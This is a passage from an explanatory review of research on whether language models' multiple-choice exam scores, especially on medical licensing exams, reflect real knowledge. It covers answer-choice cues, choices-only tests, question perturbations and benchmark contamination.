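All the models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the choices before reasoning than when they wrote their own answers. The gap was even larger for reasoning models. Nearly all of them scored above 90% with the choices, so they differed mainly in their free-response scores, where o3 reached 77%. The reasoning models with the highest values of E were mostly small, with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

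Answer choices help a model that is still reasoning because they can reveal a mistake. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a thermodynamics question that asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen slowly doubles its volume at constant temperature. Without the choices, the model Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. The recorded answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. None of the ten choices in the original question is close to 2.89, so a model that could see them would have evidence of an error. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically worked out an answer first and, if it wasn't on the list, either tried again or went through the choices one at a time.

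Models can also pick the choice closest to a wrong result they reached, as some did in the environmental science calculations. Raman and colleagues found that when a reasoning model was right with the choices but wrong without them, it had picked the closest choice only about 23% of the time. Two small Gemma models, which aren't reasoning models, did so more than 80% of the time. Reasoning models must therefore get most of their advantage from the choices in some other way.

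The third format let the model use the choices only to report an answer it already had, which was meant to remove the advantage. But some models wrote the right answer and then named the wrong letter. The rate ranged from under 1% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Raman and colleagues compensated by giving credit if either the written answer or the letter was right. They also subtracted what each model could score from the choices alone. Even after these adjustments, all but one of the models in this comparison did better when they could reason with the choices in view.

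Most reasoning models can't take the third format as designed, because they always reason before answering. When the researchers let them reason again after seeing the choices, the models did even better than in the ordinary format, again with credit for either answer. The Qwen3 models could take the third format as designed because their reasoning can be switched off for the second step. They gained more from reasoning with the choices visible than any non-reasoning model did.

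Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good guide to free-response performance if the model finishes reasoning before it sees the choices. Exam benchmarks usually show the choices with the question, so a reasoning model can compare its work with them throughout its reasoning.

### Questions that are too vague without their choices

The main objection to these comparisons is that many multiple-choice questions are incomplete without their choices. "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", a MedMCQA question about a milk tooth, has many correct answers, and only the choices show which one the examiner had in mind. Other questions make sense without the choices but don't show how specific the answer should be. A model can know the subject and still fail such questions when the choices are hidden.

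Nananukul and Kejriwal don't report removing vague questions like these, and the one about the milk tooth comes from their own test set. Suppose no model can answer the vague questions unaided, and they are otherwise no harder than the rest. If one question in ten is vague, free-response accuracy on the others is about 57%, and E falls from 19 points to about 15. E would fall to zero only if about a third of the questions were vague.

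About a third of the questions in a multiple-choice benchmark may be unsuitable for asking without the choices. Raman and colleagues removed questions whose stems referred to the choices, such as "which of the following", or were unfinished sentences. This left 63% of the questions in a collection of benchmarks that included MedMCQA. Chandak and colleagues had two people rate whether each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was specific enough to answer without the choices and had only one correct answer. They kept 126, or 64%.

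But both filters also remove questions that a model could answer. For example, "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" contains a forbidden phrase but is clear without the choices. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their filter probably discarded usable questions.

Accuracy falls even on questions that are clear without their choices, so unclear questions can't explain the whole drop. On 126 questions that Chandak and colleagues had filtered for clarity, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models. The best models scored 60%. A model at that level would gain only 10 points by guessing blindly at the remaining questions on a four-choice test.

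Researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B on hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The model solved about 52% when it had to write the answer, and did much better on a multiple-choice version. In 85% of the cases where the two results disagreed, it picked the right choice but failed to produce the right answer. Vague questions can't explain the gap, because the problems were written for free-response answers and other researchers added the choices later.

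The other two studies apparently had no separate filter, but their questions are less likely to be vague because Suzgun and colleagues asked for concrete details such as a name, date or figure, and Fang and colleagues used only cases that ask for a diagnosis. If all of their questions had four choices, their averages give an E of about 9 points, close to the 10 for the news questions and about half of Nananukul and Kejriwal's 19.

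The figure of 9 may be too low, because Fang and colleagues gave their judge model the answer choices and had it pick the one that best described the tested model's diagnosis. With this method, a vague or slightly wrong diagnosis can easily be counted as correct. When two doctors reviewed a sample without knowing the judge's decisions, they confirmed only 69% of the matches it had accepted.

It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between 9 and 19 is due to clearer questions, because the studies mostly tested different models. Two models answered MedMCQA questions in both studies. For MedGemma 27B, E was 26 points on Nananukul and Kejriwal's general sample and 7 on the diagnosis questions. For GPT-OSS 20B, the figures were 18 and 16. Vague stems probably inflate the 31-point drop, perhaps by several points, but they can't explain the gap that remains on questions with clear stems.

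Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by selecting the questions first. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes free-response questions made only from exam items that a reader can answer from the text alone. But selection changes what the test covers. When Chandak and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the number of questions on law, psychology and history fell sharply, while subjects with numerical answers kept a larger share of theirs.

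Law questions are especially difficult to convert to free response. Raman and colleagues cite one that asks whether a state court should look to federal or state law to decide the effect of a judgment. Each choice gives both an answer and a reason, and several share the same answer, so a model must also find the right reason. Their grading program couldn't mark a written reply to such a question. None of these studies gives a separate free-response score for law, so it is unclear how far a model's bar exam score would fall without the choices.

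## What models can infer from the answer choices alone

A choices-only test is the reverse of the free-response test. The model sees the answer choices but not the stem, and has to pick one. On the gout item, it would see only "septic arthritis", "gout", "rheumatoid arthritis" and "osteoarthritis". If the choices contained no clues to the answer, models would get about a quarter of such items right. They usually do better, so the choices must contain some clues. It is harder to find out whether models use those clues in a normal exam, where they can also read the stem.

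### Five kinds of cue

The correct choice is often the longest, probably because the writer adds qualifications to prevent disputes. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, measured this on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Someone who always picked the longest choice would have got 34.6% of the 839 valid questions right, compared with 25% by chance. The rule worked best on the medical exam (39.4%) and worst on the psychology exam (31.9%). It fails on the gout item, where the longest choice is rheumatoid arthritis.

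Picking the odd one out works on the gout item, since gout is the only one of the four diseases without "arthritis" in its name. In their study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues describe a question from a school science benchmark about what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The choices are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the choices, picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

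Overlap between the choices can also support the opposite guess. People often write distractors by changing one part of the correct answer, so the correct choice tends to have the most in common with the others. If the choices are 10 mg by mouth, 20 mg by mouth, 40 mg by mouth and 10 mg by injection, the best guess is 10 mg by mouth, which combines the most common dose with the most common route. This rule would eliminate gout, because the other three choices share a word that it lacks. A test-taker who knows both rules still has to guess which one applies.

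If a question's stem ends in "an", every choice that begins with a consonant sound is probably wrong. A choices-only test can't detect this grammatical cue because it leaves out the stem, so it misses some of the help that the format gives. Educators' rules for writing questions forbid such mismatches, but they are common. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to check twelve benchmarks for faults, and grammatical mismatch was among the five most frequent writing errors.

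A model can also try to guess the hidden question. Balepur and colleagues illustrate this with four choices: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three don't break down naturally, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the can. Inferring the question this way requires some of the knowledge that the question was meant to test. Guessing the question would not help much with the gout item, because "What is the most likely diagnosis?" is easy to guess but fits all four choices, and the symptoms that distinguish them are in the stem.

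### The first tests on large models

Researchers had used incomplete questions for years to find cues in their datasets, but they had to train a model for each test. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to show that large language models could beat chance from the choices alone, with only a few examples in the prompt. They tested four open models on MMLU, on the school science questions of ARC, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. In 11 of 12 cases, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the letter that was most often correct. The largest gain was by LLaMA-2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

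The researchers then looked for the cause:

- To test for memory, they showed the question with four copies of the correct answer, or with four blanks. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models scored about the same as the baseline.
- To test for cues within single choices, they showed each choice by itself and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU the models did worse this way than when they saw all four choices together, which suggests that they compare the choices with each other.
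- To test for guessing the question, they had each model write a question to fit the choices and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU this worked about as well as the plain choices-only test. The researchers also read 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the right choice. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original.

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, think memory matters more than this. They gave 17 open models only the choices from six benchmarks. When they replaced the distractors with others from the same subject, Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They suspect models remember particular sets of choices from their training data. The earlier memory test would have missed this because it removed the original choices. But a model that compares the choices would also do worse when the distractors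 change.

Training LLaMA-2 7B on questions from 15 MMLU subjects raised its choices-only score on those subjects from 30.8% to 63.1%, so memory can produce high scores. Its score also rose from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 other subjects, which it had not been trained on. Memory of the questions can't explain that second rise, so the model had presumably also learned something general about what correct choices look like.

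### Why model-written distractors leak more

To measure how much a model can learn from answer choices alone, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a benchmark's answer choices and answer keys, without the question stems. They then tested it on questions that were not in the training data. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

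These figures show how much a model can infer from the choices after fine-tuning has taught it the benchmark's patterns. They probably overstate what the same model would infer without fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B scored 23% when it was only prompted with the MMLU-Pro choices.

To make MMLU-Pro harder to guess than MMLU, its developers had GPT-4 Turbo write extra distractors, which raised the number of choices from four to ten. But a classifier that can recognise GPT-4 Turbo's style can discard them and choose among the original four. If it discarded all of them, it should do about as well as on MMLU, and the two accuracies, 41% and 39%, are close. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks don't contain the same questions, but it suggests that the added distractors did little to stop a trained classifier from guessing.

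The same weakness is more extreme in HellaSwag, where people wrote all the correct answers and a model wrote all the distractors. Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached 87% accuracy on this benchmark.

Having a language model write both the questions and the choices doesn't solve the problem. YourBench is a tool that does this from a document, and on its imitation of MMLU the classifier scored 61%, compared with 39% on the original. Since a model wrote all the choices, a difference in authorship can't be the cause. A likelier explanation is that the model takes the correct answer from the document but has to make up the distractors, which come out vaguer or less natural.

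### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

The best-known demonstration that models can pass a medical exam without knowing the material uses questions that models wrote. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex. A doctor wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The two models then wrote a total of 488 four-choice questions in the style of the USMLE. The researchers also had the questions translated into French.

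No model could have learned about the Glianorex in training, and none saw the textbooks. Fourteen models still averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had recently taken at least one part of the USMLE answered 100 of the English questions, and each scored 27%, about the same as guessing. They said they mostly had to guess because the questions depended on invented terms.

The researchers then tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 70.1% with the stems and 46.5% on the choices alone. So the choices accounted for about 21 points above chance and the stems for another 24, although the stems could not help the model recall any facts about the organ. The model's written reasoning suggests that it gained some of those points by assuming that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like real ones, which was sometimes right, and some through exam technique. In one case, it reasoned that highly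 specific answers are often correct when the others are generic. The researchers found no sign that it favoured longer choices.

Griot and colleagues conclude that scores on medical exams may partly reflect skill at taking tests. Models with higher MedQA scores also tended to do better on the Glianorex exam, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion because a more capable model would probably do better on both exams anyway.

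A bigger problem is that language models wrote the questions. A model may correctly guess how an imaginary organ works because another model invented it, and both tend to produce similar inventions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than half of the questions and then took the exam. The researchers had two models write questions separately to make sure that the result did not depend on one of them, but this doesn't rule out habits that language models share. The two physicians rated the questions 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7 for quality, so any cues these habits left were not obvious to a careful reader. The study shows that a model can score well on a professional-looking exam without knowing the subject, but it is weaker evidence about exams written by people.

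### When models work out the missing question

Newer models do well when they see only the answer choices, often by reconstructing the question. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without the questions. To see how reasoning models do this, Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 samples of their written reasoning by strategy. When a model guessed the question and then picked the right choice, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it picked a wrong choice. Shallow cues were more common in reasoning that led to wrong choices than in reasoning that led to right ones.

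Inferring the question from the answer choices helps a model little when it can already read the question. But picking the odd one out works just as well when the question is visible, so that kind of cue could raise a normal exam score.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of success separately. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the choices and had each model pick an answer and guess the question. An item counted as having a shortcut only if most of the models picked the right choice and the guessed question differed from the real one. The largest change was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the share of items that appeared to have shortcuts fell from 83% to 6%.

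The 6% may be too low. The researchers found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, so a model that seems to have inferred a question may instead have memorized it. The judge model that compared the questions also agreed with human annotators only 82% of the time. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most of the choices-only success on TruthfulQA would not be evidence of shortcuts.

### Cues that exist and cues that models use

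A cue in the choices may not affect a model's score, because the model may be able to answer correctly without it. Several studies have looked for signs that models use cues when the prompt also includes the stem.

Balepur and Rudinger drew their pairs of questions, which share the same two choices but have different answers, from 7,611 existing questions. A program paired two questions whenever the correct answer to each matched, or nearly matched, a distractor in the other. This produced 820 questions without the risk that newly written ones would introduce new cues.

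The twelve models kept almost the same ranking, which would have changed if some relied on cues much more than others. Its correlation with the ranking on the original questions (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order) was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. Only three or four of the 66 pairs of models swapped places. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier.

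For a more direct check on recent models, García-Hidalgo and colleagues used the Spanish exams to train a simple classifier on eleven surface features, including the length and position of each choice, words such as "always", and overlap with the stem's wording. They trained it on three exams at a time and tested it on the fourth. It got 34.4% of the questions right, no better than picking the longest choice.

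If GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models relied on these features, they should have done better on the questions that the classifier got right. They averaged 93.2% on those questions and 91.7% on the rest, but human candidates also found the first group easier. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers found that the models' odds of answering correctly were slightly lower on the questions the classifier got right (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04). This is no evidence that the models relied on the features, although the researchers caution that it doesn't prove the models ignored them.

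A large effect was hardly possible on these exams, because a cue helps only with questions that a model can't otherwise answer. Suppose a model knows half the answers, picks the longest choice on the rest, and gets 34.6% of those right. It would score 67.3%, about five points more than by guessing at random. A model that knows 90% of the answers would gain only about one point.

*BenchMarker* reports similar results for other benchmarks. Ten models averaged about 77% both on questions with shortcuts and on those without, and removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking.

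Weaker models appear to depend more on the choices. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines the choices from several related questions into one list and has models match each question to its answer. Five questions with four choices each make a list of twenty. The longer list shouldn't hurt a model that recognises the right answer, but a model that gets there by ruling out three weak distractors should do worse, because the list also contains plausible answers to the other questions.

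On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 3 points, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 24. On MMLU-Pro they lost 1 and 18. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, still lost about 7 points on GPQA. Longer lists alone did not cause the drop. When the researchers filled the list with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as in the normal format. All the models had to answer with little or no reasoning, so the results may differ when they can think first. A model can also rule out a distractor because it knows the subject, so shallow cues don't account for all the lost points.

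Shallow cues also seem too weak to explain how much the choices help on medical exams. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, models seem to have picked the right choice on about 64% of the questions they couldn't answer without the choices. Always picking the longest choice would have scored 39% on the Spanish medical exam. Most of the difference probably comes from partial medical knowledge.

### Whether real exams leak less

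The available figures suggest that answer choices reveal less about the correct answer in exams written by people than in tests written partly or wholly by models. Chandak and colleagues' classifier beat chance by 14 points on MMLU, which consists largely of questions from human exams, by 31 points on MMLU-Pro, and by 62 points on HellaSwag. *BenchMarker* counted shortcuts in 12% of MMLU questions and 31% of HellaSwag questions.

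The *BenchMarker* count for MMLU-Pro is also 12%, which seems to contradict the classifier's result. But some items count as having a shortcut only because the models guessed luckily, which happens less often with ten choices than with four, so the 12% may include more real cues in MMLU-Pro. The models also had no training on the benchmark, so they may have missed differences in style that a classifier can learn.

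Real exams contain cues too. In the official Spanish exams that help decide who gets a specialist training place, the longest choice was correct more often than chance would predict. A classifier that counts words and checks positions would miss any cue that depends on meaning, so 34% is a minimum for what can be inferred from the choices alone. García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not run the better test of giving only the choices to a strong language model.

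Accuracy from the choices alone also varies by subject. Cao and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B scored above 50% this way in more than half of MMLU's subjects, but close to chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the choices are often all numbers or combinations of true and false. A list of four similar diagnoses may contain few cues for the same reason, while a law question whose choices each include a ruling and a reason has more room for them.

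## What happens when the answer choices are changed

A choices-only test can show that cues exist, but not whether a model relies on them when it can read the whole question. A more direct check is to change the question slightly and see whether the model's answer changes. A model that can identify gout from the crystals should pick it whether it is choice B or choice D. If accuracy falls when the choices are reordered, something other than knowledge of gout was adding to the score.

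Researchers make several kinds of change, shown here on the gout item.

| Change | The gout item afterwards |
|---|---|
| New order | Gout moves from B to D |
| New labels | Dashes replace the letters A to D |
| Reworded stem | "Which diagnosis is most probable?" |
| Reworded choice | "Gout" becomes "gouty arthritis" |
| Extra distractor | "Appendicitis" joins the list as choice E |
| Replaced distractors | "Asthma", "glaucoma" and "appendicitis" replace the other three diseases |
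| None-of-the-above substitution | "None of the other answers" replaces gout |

The first six changes leave the right answer on the list, and in recent tests most of them lowered the strongest models' accuracy only slightly. The last change removes the right answer, and accuracy often falls by 20 points or more.

### Order and labels

In 2023 and 2024, several groups found that accuracy could depend heavily on the order of the choices. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes an experiment that moved the correct answer to the same position in every question, which changed models' scores dramatically. Another experiment replaced the letters with emoji, which lowered accuracy more than reordering did. Some models also favoured a particular letter, such as A, whichever answer it labelled.

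These effects also appear in smaller open models. Nowak and colleagues tested 13 of them, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question had four random choices, one arbitrarily marked as correct, so guessing would score about 25%. The prompt began with five solved examples, in which the correct answer was in the same position as in the test question. No model averaged below 40%, and some scored above 95%. Some models, such as GPT-OSS, openly used the answers to the examples in their reasoning.

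Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, which a program matched to the nearest choice. On five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy across answer orders fell to about a third of what it had been, while average accuracy hardly changed. Letters and positions had therefore made the scores less stable without raising them much.

### Reworded exam questions

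In March 2026, Ul Haq and Cabot tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the two models that had passed all 30 of the researchers' software testing exams, had merely memorised the questions. The researchers took up to 87 questions that each model had answered correctly and changed them in six ways, producing 515 altered questions per model. A certified software tester confirmed that the changes kept the meaning. GPT-5 answered 93.6% of the altered questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered 91.5% correctly.

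The table shows how many mistakes each model made, out of about 86 questions per change.

| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Choices reordered | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant choices added | 5 | 7 |
| All choices replaced with irrelevant ones and "none of the above" | 12 | 8 |

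Some of these mistakes would probably have occurred even if the questions had not been changed. The sample contained only questions that the model had got right the first time, perhaps by luck, so random variation could only lower the score. GPT-5's answers vary from run to run, and Ul Haq and Cabot don't report asking the unaltered questions again for comparison.

The result is good evidence that the two models weren't just matching exact wording, but weaker evidence that the questions weren't in their training data, because some of the changes were very small. One turned "Which of the following statements is true for feature phones?" into "Which of the given claims is true for feature phones?", and a model that had memorised the first version could easily recognise the second.

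Rewording the choices matters more when a program scores a model by comparing the probabilities of each choice's full text. A model may know that the man has gout but assign a low probability to the benchmark's wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reworded only the correct answers to a set of school science questions, and the accuracy of a small 1-billion-parameter model rose by about 8%. When they reworded only the distractors, its accuracy fell by about 12%. They used the wording to which the model assigned the highest probability, so their method itself produced some of this effect. But they also found that large open models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters, were sensitive to phrasing.

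Most recent exam studies avoid this problem by having the model name a letter, but models are still sensitive to wording. Janeiro and colleagues cite *Brittlebench*, a 2026 study in which changes to prompts that preserved their meaning lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to 12%.

### Stress tests on medical images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran stress tests on medical questions with pictures. Nature Medicine published the work in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. Several of the tests used 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the picture, since the text might be only "What is the diagnosis?" Each question had five choices, so random guessing would score about 20%. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with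 the pictures and 37.7% without them.

Reordering the choices had little effect when the models could see the pictures. GPT-5's score rose to 70.9%, a change within the margin of error of about 7 points for a test of this size. Without the pictures, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each lost 4 to 6 points after reordering. Those drops are also small enough to be chance, although accuracy fell for every model.

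The researchers then replaced the distractors with choices from other questions in the collection. Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell as they replaced more distractors, and it dropped to chance (20%) when they replaced all four. Its advantage over guessing had therefore come from the original choices, either because they contained cues or because the model remembered them. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that new distractors lower a model's score when it can't see the question.

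With the pictures, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. Gu and colleagues suspect that apparent medical competence may come from shallow elimination. But a doctor looking at a picture of a rash would also find it easier to rule out a broken wrist than a similar skin disease. The rise shows how much a person's or a model's score depends on the quality of the distractors.

Replacing one wrong answer with "Unknown" also raised scores, by about 5 points for GPT-5. The models could easily eliminate "Unknown" and didn't use it to indicate uncertainty.

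In one test, Gu and colleagues kept the text and choices of 40 questions but replaced each picture with one that matched one of the wrong choices, making that choice correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to interpret, but drops of more than 30 points suggest that the models sometimes chose the diagnosis that usually went with the question, whatever the picture showed.

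### Removing the correct answer

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers" removes the choice that a model could recognise. On the gout question, the model has to reject septic arthritis, rheumatoid arthritis and osteoarthritis, and pick "none of the other answers". A model that has diagnosed the man's gout should be able to do this easily.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct choice with "None of the other answers" in 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that the new choice was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

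Every model did worse on the altered questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost the least, falling from 92.6% to 83.8%, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, falling from 80.9% to 42.6%. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's true loss could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

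Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the models were matching patterns. Losing the points gained from lucky guesses can't explain a drop as large as Llama's. By the guessing formula, a model that scores 80.9% on four-choice questions can answer about 75% of them without guessing. It should still get about 75% of the altered questions right, even if it never guesses "none of the other answers".

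But the altered version requires the model to rule out every remaining choice, not just pick the best of four. Partial knowledge also helps less. A model that would recognise gout on the list, but couldn't name it unaided, may choose septic arthritis when gout is missing. The drop in scores therefore reflects some of the same dependence on the choices that the free-response tests measure, and it doesn't show that the model had memorised anything.

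In a larger test across many subjects, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco's *None of the Others* (2025) removed the correct answers from 13,346 MMLU questions and from 950 questions in a private Spanish university entrance exam. On the English MMLU questions, the models' average accuracy fell from about 66% to 30%. Here too, reasoning models lost less accuracy. o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%.

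The owners of the private exam have never published it, so models are unlikely to have seen its questions. Average accuracy on the Spanish version still fell from about 69% to 38% when the answer choices were changed. Most of that drop must have a cause other than memorized questions.

One likely cause of the lower scores is that some models tend to avoid "none of the other answers". GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on MMLU, far below what random guessing would score. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that such models have learned from ordinary exams that this choice is common but seldom correct. If so, the 9% score partly reflects that habit and is a poor measure of how much the model knows.

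Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, reduced this problem by replacing a random choice with "None of the above", so that it was sometimes right. They also began the prompt with five solved examples, usually including at least one in which "None of the above" was right. The average accuracy of 18 open models on six benchmarks fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. This drop understates the effect of removing the correct answer, because on a four-choice test the method removes it from only about a quarter of the questions it alters.

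Reasoning reduced the drop in scores for some models. When Elhady and colleagues asked for step-by-step answers to three versions of MMLU, two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output lost 2 to 2.5 points, compared with an average of about 5. A model that reasons first has a chance to work out its own answer and detect that it isn't among the choices.

### The Polish medical exams

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (June 2026) is the largest medical test of this kind. It collects more than 38,000 five-choice questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, and tests 21 models. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones.

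These figures are averages over three different changes:

- Some questions list numbered statements, with choices such as "1, 3 and 4". In the altered version, the model has to say which statements are true without seeing those combinations.
- Some questions have a choice such as "answers C and D are correct". The researchers removed it, and the model has to pick both C and D.
- In the rest, "None of the answers is correct" replaces the correct choice.

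The first two changes make guessing much harder. The model gets credit only for exactly the right set, and five statements can form 31 different sets, so a blind guess has a 1 in 31 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 5 on the original question. Part of the drop in scores on these questions therefore comes from fewer lucky guesses, as in the free-response tests.

Replacing the correct answer lowered scores by even more than the averages. On the questions altered this way, Qwen3.5-122B lost about 31 points in English and 35 in Polish. On the final exam for medical graduates, taken in Polish, its score fell from 88.3% to 52.8%.

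The researchers generally restricted the output to the answer itself, which left models little opportunity to reason and may have lowered their scores considerably. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1% on the English version of the graduates' exam, below the chance level of 20%. It scored 42.6% on Bedi and colleagues' altered questions, where it could reason first, although the comparison is rough because the questions were different. A hospital would have little reason to stop a model from reasoning.

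After the change, the score of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish graduates' exam but fell from 63.4% to 20.1% on the English version. The researchers attribute the rise to a bias towards "None of the answers is correct". A model that always picked this choice would score 100% on a test where that is always the correct answer, so a high score on such a test doesn't by itself show that the model reasoned well.

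The substitution can also spoil a question. Elhady and colleagues cite one that asks which definition "best describes" media convergence. Once the best definition is removed, the second-best becomes the right answer, and "None of the above" is wrong. They estimate that about 20% of MMLU questions are of this type, and they left those unchanged. The gout question has a similar weakness because it asks for the "most likely" diagnosis. With gout removed, a candidate could defend septic arthritis as the most likely disease on the list.

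A clinician checked Bedi and colleagues' 100 questions and removed those in which the new choice wasn't correct, leaving 68. The Polish researchers selected their questions with automatic text searches. They expect few errors from this, but if errors were as common as in Bedi and colleagues' sample, the Polish drop would be hard to interpret. If a third of the altered questions still had a defensible answer other than the new choice, and Qwen3.5-122B picked it whenever it had known the original answer, that would account for almost 30 of the 35 points it lost on the graduates' exam. Such questions can't explain the drops that Bedi and colleagues found, because those were measured after every item had been checked.

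### Whether the altered questions are harder for people too

A defender of exam scores can reply that removing the correct answer from the choices makes a question harder for anyone. If doctors also lost 20 points, a similar drop in a model's score would not show a weakness specific to models.

Some evidence supports this reply. Educators disagree about whether to use "none of the above". Elhady and colleagues summarise research that found the option can undermine people's confidence and lead them to avoid it even when it is correct. Other research suggests it can help distinguish stronger students from weaker ones.

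These findings don't show how many points a doctor would lose on the altered MedQA or Polish questions. Bedi and colleagues had no human participants, and none of the other studies that removed correct answers reports human scores on its altered questions. Without human scores, nobody can tell how much of a model's drop comes from the questions being harder. The ordinary pass mark can't replace them, for the same reason as in the free-response tests.

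The reply that the changed questions are harder is weaker when two models with similar original scores fall by very different amounts. In Bedi and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 and one of the non-reasoning models each got 63 of the 68 original questions right. With the answer choices changed, DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and the other model got 40. Both faced the same added difficulty, so there is a real difference between them that the original scores did not show. The difference may be in reasoning, or only in how readily they pick an unusual choice.

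Reordering the choices or swapping in a synonym should hardly trouble a person who knows the subject, so added difficulty is also an unlikely explanation for mistakes after these changes. The strongest models now handle these changes best. On the software testing exams, GPT-5 missed only 3 or 4 of about 86 questions after either one. The large drops come mainly from a change that may well be harder for people, and mostly from models that didn't reason first or that date from early 2025 or before. No study described here tested a leading commercial model of 2026 on medical exam questions with the correct answers removed.

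Even if people find the altered questions harder, those questions test a skill that can matter at work. A doctor sometimes has to notice that none of the diagnoses under discussion fits the patient. But the scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026) warns that tests of this kind can diverge from clinical reality. A doctor who rejects every diagnosis on the list still has to work out what the patient has.

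## How much models gain from having seen exam questions before

Many exam questions have been on the web for years, often next to their answers, so some of a model's score may come from having trained on them. How much depends on whether the training data included the exact question, a close copy, or only other questions of the same type.

A model that has seen the exact question may remember the letter of the correct answer. If it has seen only a close copy, it is harder to decide whether the score is misleading. A close copy of the gout question might be a flashcard with "needle-shaped crystals" on one side and "gout" on the other, or a question-bank item about a woman with the same crystals in her knee. Students learn medicine from such material, and a model that has learned to link the crystals with gout could apply the link to a real patient. A model that has seen neither the question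 nor a close copy may still have practised on thousands of other licensing questions.

### Practice on exam-style questions

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this last kind of exposure "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They don't consider it cheating, because the training data need not contain any test questions. But models are hard to compare if some have practiced the task much more than others.

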